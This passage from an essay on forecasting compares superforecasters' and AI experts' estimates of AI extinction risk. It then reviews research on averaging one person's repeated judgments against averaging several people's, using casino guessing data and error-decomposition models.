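The groups may disagree because they compare AI with different things. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. If this is the main cause, the groups should agree where the relevant past cases are obvious. They do agree about natural threats such as asteroids, for which both put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. This agreement also counts against the idea that experts simply give higher numbers for everything.

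Superforecasters and experts disagree about nuclear war almost as much as about AI. Nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. An explanation that applies only to AI, such as that superforecasters don't follow the technical research, is therefore incomplete.

Another explanation is that the groups disagree about who has the burden of proof. A sceptic may start close to zero and wait for evidence of danger, while a concerned person wants evidence of safety before accepting a probability that low. A policy brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests assessing the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose two people agree that 5% of the weight of evidence points to catastrophe, 60% points against it and 35% points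 neither way. They could defend any probability from 5% to 40%, so one might choose 5% and the other 40%. This explanation also predicts agreement about asteroids, where there is so much evidence that the starting point hardly matters. The tournament asked for a single probability, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from the first.

The forecasts fit better with a disagreement about speed. If sceptics mainly expect events to unfold more slowly, the two groups' estimates should get closer over longer periods. The experts' estimate of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and experts put it at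 6% and 7%. The experts also gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

The adversarial collaboration also supports this. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But severe outcomes included a halving of the population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement. The disagreement about this century is also only partly about speed. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave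 this a 4% chance.

The disagreement about speed may reflect a more general belief about how fragile the world is. In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger notes that they might simply expect AI to make both of the others more likely. To test this, he suggests asking how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. AI can't have affected that, so a difference between people with higher and lower AI estimates would suggest a more general outlook.

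The measured disagreement also depends on who took part. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and many people in that movement have worried about AI for years. If selection explains why the experts were more worried, a more representative sample of experts should be closer to the superforecasters. The tournament can't test this, though Karger says its experts' estimates were similar to those in earlier surveys. Three superforecasters also told him they had declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so the typical superforecaster may be even less worried than the results suggest. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them isn't evidence about experts in general.

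Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view, and do so more freely when the outcome won't embarrass them. They found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later. The second could come from spending time with people who agree. The explanation should also apply to confident sceptics, because their forecasts for 2100 are just as unlikely to embarrass them.

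The remaining possible explanation is cognitive style. If hedgehogs are drawn to confident theories of catastrophe, the concerned participants should show more signs of hedgehog thinking than the sceptics, even among people with the same training and social circle. Their trust in long theoretical arguments fits that prediction. But a sceptic who answers every question by saying that the world changes slowly is also relying on one big idea. Neither project reports sorting its participants into foxes and hedgehogs, and no known study has measured the cognitive style of prominent people in the AI risk debate. XPT participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. As a partial test, researchers could hide the probabilities and score these explanations with the markers of reasoning that Karvetski and colleagues used.

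## Whether one person using several methods can replace several people

The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT argued for months and barely changed one another's minds. One person might do better by reasoning as each group does and then combining the answers. The last claim in the argument about AI risk assumes that a fox can do better this way.

Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler case, in which one person answers the same question more than once. The average of those answers is called the inner crowd, and the average of different people's answers is called the outer crowd. Both are usually more accurate than a single answer, but Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, describe the inner crowd's benefit as smaller.

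### What averaging can remove

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they differ between answers. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, use a model that divides each answer like this:

estimate = truth + shared bias + personal bias + noise

Shared bias is the same for everyone. Personal bias varies between people, with variance τ², but stays the same across each person's answers. Noise has variance σ² and changes with every answer.

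Suppose people lift a large suitcase and guess its weight. Large objects feel lighter than small ones of the same weight, so everyone tends to guess too low. Maria has weak arms, so she always guesses higher than most people. Her guesses also vary a little with how tired she is.

If b is the shared bias, the expected squared error of the average of t guesses from one person is:

b² + τ² + σ²/t

For the average of one guess each from T people, it is:

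b² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Asking Maria repeatedly gets rid of the noise but not the effect of her weak arms. Asking more people gets rid of both, because some of them have strong arms. Neither does anything about the shared bias. With unlimited guesses, Maria's expected squared error falls to b² + τ². The number of people who would do equally well is the T for which τ² = (τ² + σ²)/T, which gives:

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

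Averaging unlimited guesses from one person is therefore as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people if noise and personal bias have the same variance, and less accurate if personal bias varies more.

Averaging one person's repeated judgments can improve accuracy as much as averaging different people's judgments if people have almost no personal bias. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness. Some people repeated the task up to 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings helped as much as averaging different people's. Because the weights looked the same, nobody could remember an earlier ranking and repeat its mistakes. In every other comparison that Herzog and Hertwig reviewed, averaging across people improved accuracy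 more.

### A million guesses in a casino

The largest test used competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The people with the closest guesses each year shared €100,000. Many people entered several times, which gave van Dolder and van den Assem about 1.2 million guesses.

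In 2013, the average of a player's first two guesses had a squared error 21% lower than the first guess and 10% lower than the second. But some of the benefit came from learning, since players could think again or talk to other visitors before their next attempt. To remove the effect of learning, the researchers put each player's guesses in a random order before averaging them. The table gives the number of different people whose average would have been as accurate as the average of one player's guesses.

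| Guesses averaged from one person | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| Five | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| Ten | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.46 to 1.57 |
| Unlimited, from players who typically waited more than six days between guesses | 1.65 to 1.75 |

The figure of 1.46 to 1.57 implies that personal bias had about twice the variance of noise. With that ratio, the model also predicts that five guesses are worth 1.36 people, which is within the measured range. Without the random ordering, unlimited guesses were worth 1.59 to 2.06 people, so even with the benefit of learning, one person could barely match two.

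The competition also shows how large a shared bias can be. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and players made 407,622 guesses. The geometric mean of the guesses, which limits the influence of very high ones, was 41,278. This was 86% too high, and only about half of the individual guesses were less accurate. A bigger crowd would not have helped if its members judged the container in the same way.

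Opinions about AI may have a different ratio of noise to personal bias than the casino guesses did. Everyone in the casino looked at the same container, so players could differ only in things like eyesight, skill at geometry and understanding of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect other settings to have more sources of personal bias, which would make an inner crowd even less useful. People who forecast AI differ in their training, their reading and whom they talk to. But their answers can also be very noisy. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, for example, varied with his mood. No known study has measured both kinds of variation for AI risk, so the casino figure can't be assumed to apply there.

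### Making the second answer different

An inner crowd works better when the person waits between guesses. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, while averaging in one made three weeks later gave about a third.

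Delay also helped in the casino. Averaging two guesses entered together gave a squared error 16% to 18% lower than the typical error of the two. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. The correlation between a player's two guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, probably because people forgot how they had reached the first one. But the players chose how long to wait, and those who waited may have differed in other ways. A preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's study found no benefit from delay. Van Dolder and van den Assem think the effect is more robust than that, since it appeared in all three years of their data. Even so, they estimate that averaging unlimited guesses from one person, with very long gaps between them, would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

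People can also argue against themselves. In Herzog and Hertwig's "dialectical bootstrapping", people suppose that their first answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and then answer again. The two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth more often than when people just guess again, so averaging them helps more. For example, if the truth is 18 and someone guesses 10 and then 30, the average is 20, which is closer to the truth than either guess. If the guesses are 30 and 50, the average is 40, which is closer than the second guess but much further off than the first.

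Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) tested the method most like asking a fox to stand in for an opponent. In five experiments with 6,425 participants, they asked for a second estimate from the viewpoint of someone the participant often disagreed with. Combining this with the first estimate was more accurate than combining two ordinary guesses. A pessimist about AI could use this method by asking what a sceptic would estimate, and a sceptic could do the reverse.

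Averaging one's own estimate with the imagined estimate of someone who disagrees can hurt, however, when the truth lies near an end of the scale, as a small probability does. Suppose the right probability is 1% and someone's first estimate is 3%. An imagined opponent has almost no room to go lower, so the second estimate will probably be higher. If it is 30%, the average is 16.5%, far worse than the original 3%. Many superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. Averaging in a pessimist's imagined answer would make their forecasts worse if they are roughly right and could help a great deal if they are badly wrong, but they cannot tell from the method which is true.

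Researchers have also tested averaging one person's answers less on probabilities than on other quantities. Most inner-crowd studies use questions about percentages, dates or amounts that researchers can look up. When Herzog and Hertwig wrote their review, only one study had looked at confidence judgments, in which people state how sure they are of something, and it found no benefit from averaging.

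### Choosing between one's own answers

Foxes may choose the model they think suits a question instead of averaging several. Research on second guesses gives some reason to doubt that this works well. When people choose between their first and second estimates, they tend to pick the better one, but not often enough to beat averaging the two.

In one of Herzog and Hertwig's experiments, even someone who knew whether the first or second set of estimates was more accurate overall would have done no better than by averaging the two. To do better, they would have needed to know which questions to treat differently, and people seem unable to tell. A fox who always selects the model that feels right may therefore lose much of the advantage of having several models.

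This evidence comes from people choosing between their own two guesses, often about general knowledge. An experienced forecaster may have better grounds for choosing, such as knowing that a trend formula ignores a law that takes effect next month. Knowledge like that justifies departing from an average, but finding one model more sensible that day does not. People become more willing to combine their answers after challenging their own assumptions, so a fox who argues both sides may be less tempted to choose one answer over the other.

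### Why experts gain less from asking themselves again

A skilled forecaster may be a poor substitute for a group, because part of expertise is consistency, and an expert who gives nearly the same answer every time has little noise to average away. In the formula, when σ² is small, one person's repeated estimates are worth barely more than one estimate, unless the expert's personal bias is equally small.

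Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging several answers from the same person helped people who had not practised, but not those who had practised with feedback, because their answers had become accurate but also very similar. Averaging the answers of different people still helped.

The same reasoning explains why people with poorer working memory gain more from averaging their own answers. They probably retrieve fewer facts each time, so their answers depend on different facts. A larger gain from averaging can simply reflect how poor the single answers were, so it doesn't make forgetfulness an advantage overall.

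One person estimating the same thing more than once is still useful when nobody else can give an informed answer. Van Dolder and van den Assem give strictly personal matters and extreme specialisation as examples. An engineer who is the only person with access to an unreleased AI model may have to rely on their own repeated estimates for a while. In the wider debate about AI risk, however, many informed people are willing to give estimates.

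### Several methods compared with several experts

Most of these studies repeat one method, with at most a change of viewpoint. A fox might use methods that differ much more, such as extending a trend, looking up similar cases and modelling what companies will do. Winkler and Clemen's *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004) is the closest direct comparison.

They studied judgments of correlation, which is how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. A researcher can ask for such a judgment in several ways. For height and weight, the researcher could ask for the correlation itself, or ask how likely it is that the taller of two people is also the heavier. If height and weight follow bell curves, an answer of 75% to the second question corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. But people may think about the two questions differently and give answers that don't match.

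Winkler and Clemen averaged estimates from one expert using several methods, several experts using one method, and several experts using several methods. Adding methods or experts improved accuracy, with smaller gains from each further addition, but adding experts generally helped much more. The most accurate averages came from several experts who were also good individually, so the choice of experts matters as well as their number. Adding experts or methods also made the accuracy of the average less variable, which reduces the risk of a very bad estimate.

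This supports the case for a group over a fox, but the pattern is not universal, and Winkler and Clemen discuss conditions that could change it. One likely condition is how much the methods differ. Asking one person for a correlation in several ways mostly draws on the same knowledge. If Maria wrongly believes that tall people are usually thin, looking up a table of heights and weights would correct her, but rewording the question would not.

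The benefit also depends on whether the methods are equally good. In two experiments, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of judging how strongly quantities are related, and asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. A fox who starts with the best method and adds worse ones may gain little, even if the methods' errors differ.

### When several people add little

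Groups have a similar problem, because members often agree for reasons other than being right. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models experts who combine pieces of information, called cues. A doctor's cues might be test results, and an AI forecaster's might be benchmark scores and company spending. Each expert's judgment is a weighted sum of the cues plus some random error.

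The agreement between experts limits the benefit of asking more of them. If J experts' answers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent experts is:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, thirteen such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. Studies of economic modelling have found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. At those levels, even an unlimited group is equivalent to at most about 1.2 independent experts.

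These numbers aren't directly comparable with the casino results, which compare one person with other members of the same crowd, not with fully independent judges. High agreement isn't always a fault either, since experts who all track the truth closely must agree. But Broomell and Budescu calculated how strongly experts' answers would have to correlate just because they were accurate, and in their examples the figure never exceeded 0.5. Experts whose answers correlate much more strongly than that are probably relying on overlapping information.

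In the model, experts usually agree mainly because their cues are closely related, and how they weight the cues matters less. Broomell and Budescu simulated groups of 1,000 experts with eight moderately related cues and four styles of weighting, from using a single cue to spreading weight across all eight. The experts agreed on which four cues were best but ranked them differently, and their final answers still depended little on the style of weighting. So if two AI forecasters read the same benchmark reports, the second may add little to the first, even if one focuses on coding scores and the other on mathematics. Their forecasts are likely to overlap even more if they talk to each other before answering.

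In the model, consulting another expert usually helps more than giving the existing experts another cue. An extra cue can even do slight harm when it is closely related to the others. It helps more than an extra expert in a few cases where the cues are unrelated, or when it is different enough to make the whole set much less repetitive.

An experiment with 16 fantasy-baseball players shows how using more methods can replace adding more people. The players estimated the value of real players from statistics, without seeing their names. Four people who used four closely related statistics gave answers with an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.66 for another four people, who used five somewhat less related statistics, and 0.77 for five people who used four sufficiently different statistics. In this case, the extra statistic improved the group slightly more than the extra person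 did. This is weak evidence about which is better in general, because there were so few people and the statistics varied between groups.

A cue is a piece of information, though, so a fox who analyses the same benchmark scores in three ways has added no cues. Broomell and Budescu's exceptions apply more naturally to a fox who finds new cues by reading company accounts, court filings or interviews with engineers.

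Their model assumes that experts have no bias and never count the same cue in opposite directions, which limits how well it applies to AI risk. Many people who argue about AI have read the same papers and still disagree by a factor of ten or more, because some see a warning in what others consider ordinary progress. Explaining this disagreement requires a bias that people share with their own side but not with the other.

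### When a whole community leans the same way

The casino model can include this by giving each community its own bias. People in one community may read the same blogs, attend the same conferences and dismiss the same objections. Suppose that this bias has a variance of 4 across communities, personal bias has a variance of 2, noise has a variance of 1, and no bias is shared by everyone.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and do not measure any real group. The ratio of personal bias to noise roughly matches the casino data, but the figure for the community is invented.

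| Estimates averaged | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| Unlimited estimates from one person | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| One estimate each from two members | 4 + (2 + 1)/2 | 5.5 |
| One estimate each from unlimited members | 4 | 4 |
| One estimate from a member and one from an outsider | (4 + 2 + 1)/2 | 3.5 |

When a community shares a bias, adding estimates from more of its members never reduces that bias. Adding one outsider's estimate helps more, because the outsider's bias is independent and so partly cancels the community's. A survey of a thousand people who learned about AI risk from the same few writers could therefore be less informative than two estimates from people who have never met.

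Outsiders may know much less than members, but an outsider whose estimates are only moderately worse is still very useful. If the outsider's expected squared error is V, a plain average of the member's and outsider's estimates has an expected squared error of (7 + V)/4. This average beats the member alone if V is below 21, which is three times the member's own error. It beats the average of an unlimited number of members if V is below 9.

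The benefit of averaging across two communities depends on how independent their biases are. If the biases have a correlation of r, the error of the average is 3.5 + 2r. This is lower than the error from averaging two members of the same community whenever r is below 1, but lower than the error from averaging unlimited members only if r is below 0.25. Two communities that look separate may exceed that threshold if both get their picture of AI from the same company announcements. The XPT's experts and superforecasters had different social ties, but that doesn't show how independent their errors were.

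The scale used to average two communities' forecasts also affects the result. A plain average of the XPT's two medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, is 1.7%, while averaging the logarithms gives 1.1%. In the casino, the choice of scale made a very large difference, because the plain average of all guesses was 346% too high even in the best year. The model explains why combining the groups could help, but not which average of two small probabilities is best.

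### When a fox could do better

The casino figure applies to a person who keeps using a similar approach. A fox could do better by borrowing methods from outside their community, if some of the community's bias comes from its methods rather than its members' other habits. For example, economists might share a bias because they all use the same kind of model. An economist who used a biologist's model would partly escape that bias, while a biologist who used the economists' model would pick it up.

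Let m be the part of the community's bias variance that comes from its method. The rest, 4 − m, stays with members whatever method they use. Suppose a fox averages the community's method with one outside method, whose bias is independent and equally large, and repeats both until the noise disappears. The fox's expected squared error is:

(4 − m) + m/2 + 2 = 6 − m/2

Using the same invented variances, the next table gives the number of community members whose average would do equally well.

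| Share of the community's bias that comes from its method | Fox's expected squared error | Equivalent number of members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 5.5 | 2 |
| Half | 5 | 3 |
| All | 4 | Unlimited |

If none of the bias comes from the method, the fox is again equivalent to 1.5 people, as in the casino. If a quarter of it does, the fox matches two members, and with any larger share the fox does better than they do. But even if all of it comes from the method, the fox's error of 4 is higher than the 3.5 from asking one real outsider, because the fox has the same personal bias with both methods, while averaging with another person reduces that bias. A fox with three fully independent methods could reach 3.3 and narrowly beat the member and the outsider, though few people are likely to master three communities' methods that well.

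A method probably lets in more bias the more choices it leaves to the person using it. Two people who apply the same formula to the same data get the same answer, whatever they believe about AI. But "look at similar cases from history" leaves the most important choice, which cases to use, to each person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the sceptics and the concerned group both reasoned from past cases but chose different ones. A sceptic who borrowed the other group's approach could easily return to the cases that sceptics prefer.

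Borrowed methods can also share an input, as when Cotra's six biological anchors all used the same mistaken growth rate. A fox who borrows an outsider's method should therefore also use the outsider's data and choice of cases, preferably settling on them before seeing the answer. Asking someone from the outsider's community to check the work would also help, since a person who has only read about a method may not notice when they are using it badly.

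Researchers could test how much bias comes from methods by having people from two communities answer the same questions with both communities' methods. Suppose an AI safety researcher estimates a risk at 20% with their own method and 15% with a superforecaster's, while the superforecaster estimates 1% with their own method and 2% with the researcher's. The estimates would depend mostly on who made them, and a fox from either community would be a poor substitute for someone from the other. If instead the researcher's estimate fell to 2% and the superforecaster's rose to 18% when they swapped methods, a fox who learned both methods could supply much of what the other person adds. No known study has tried this with AI risk.
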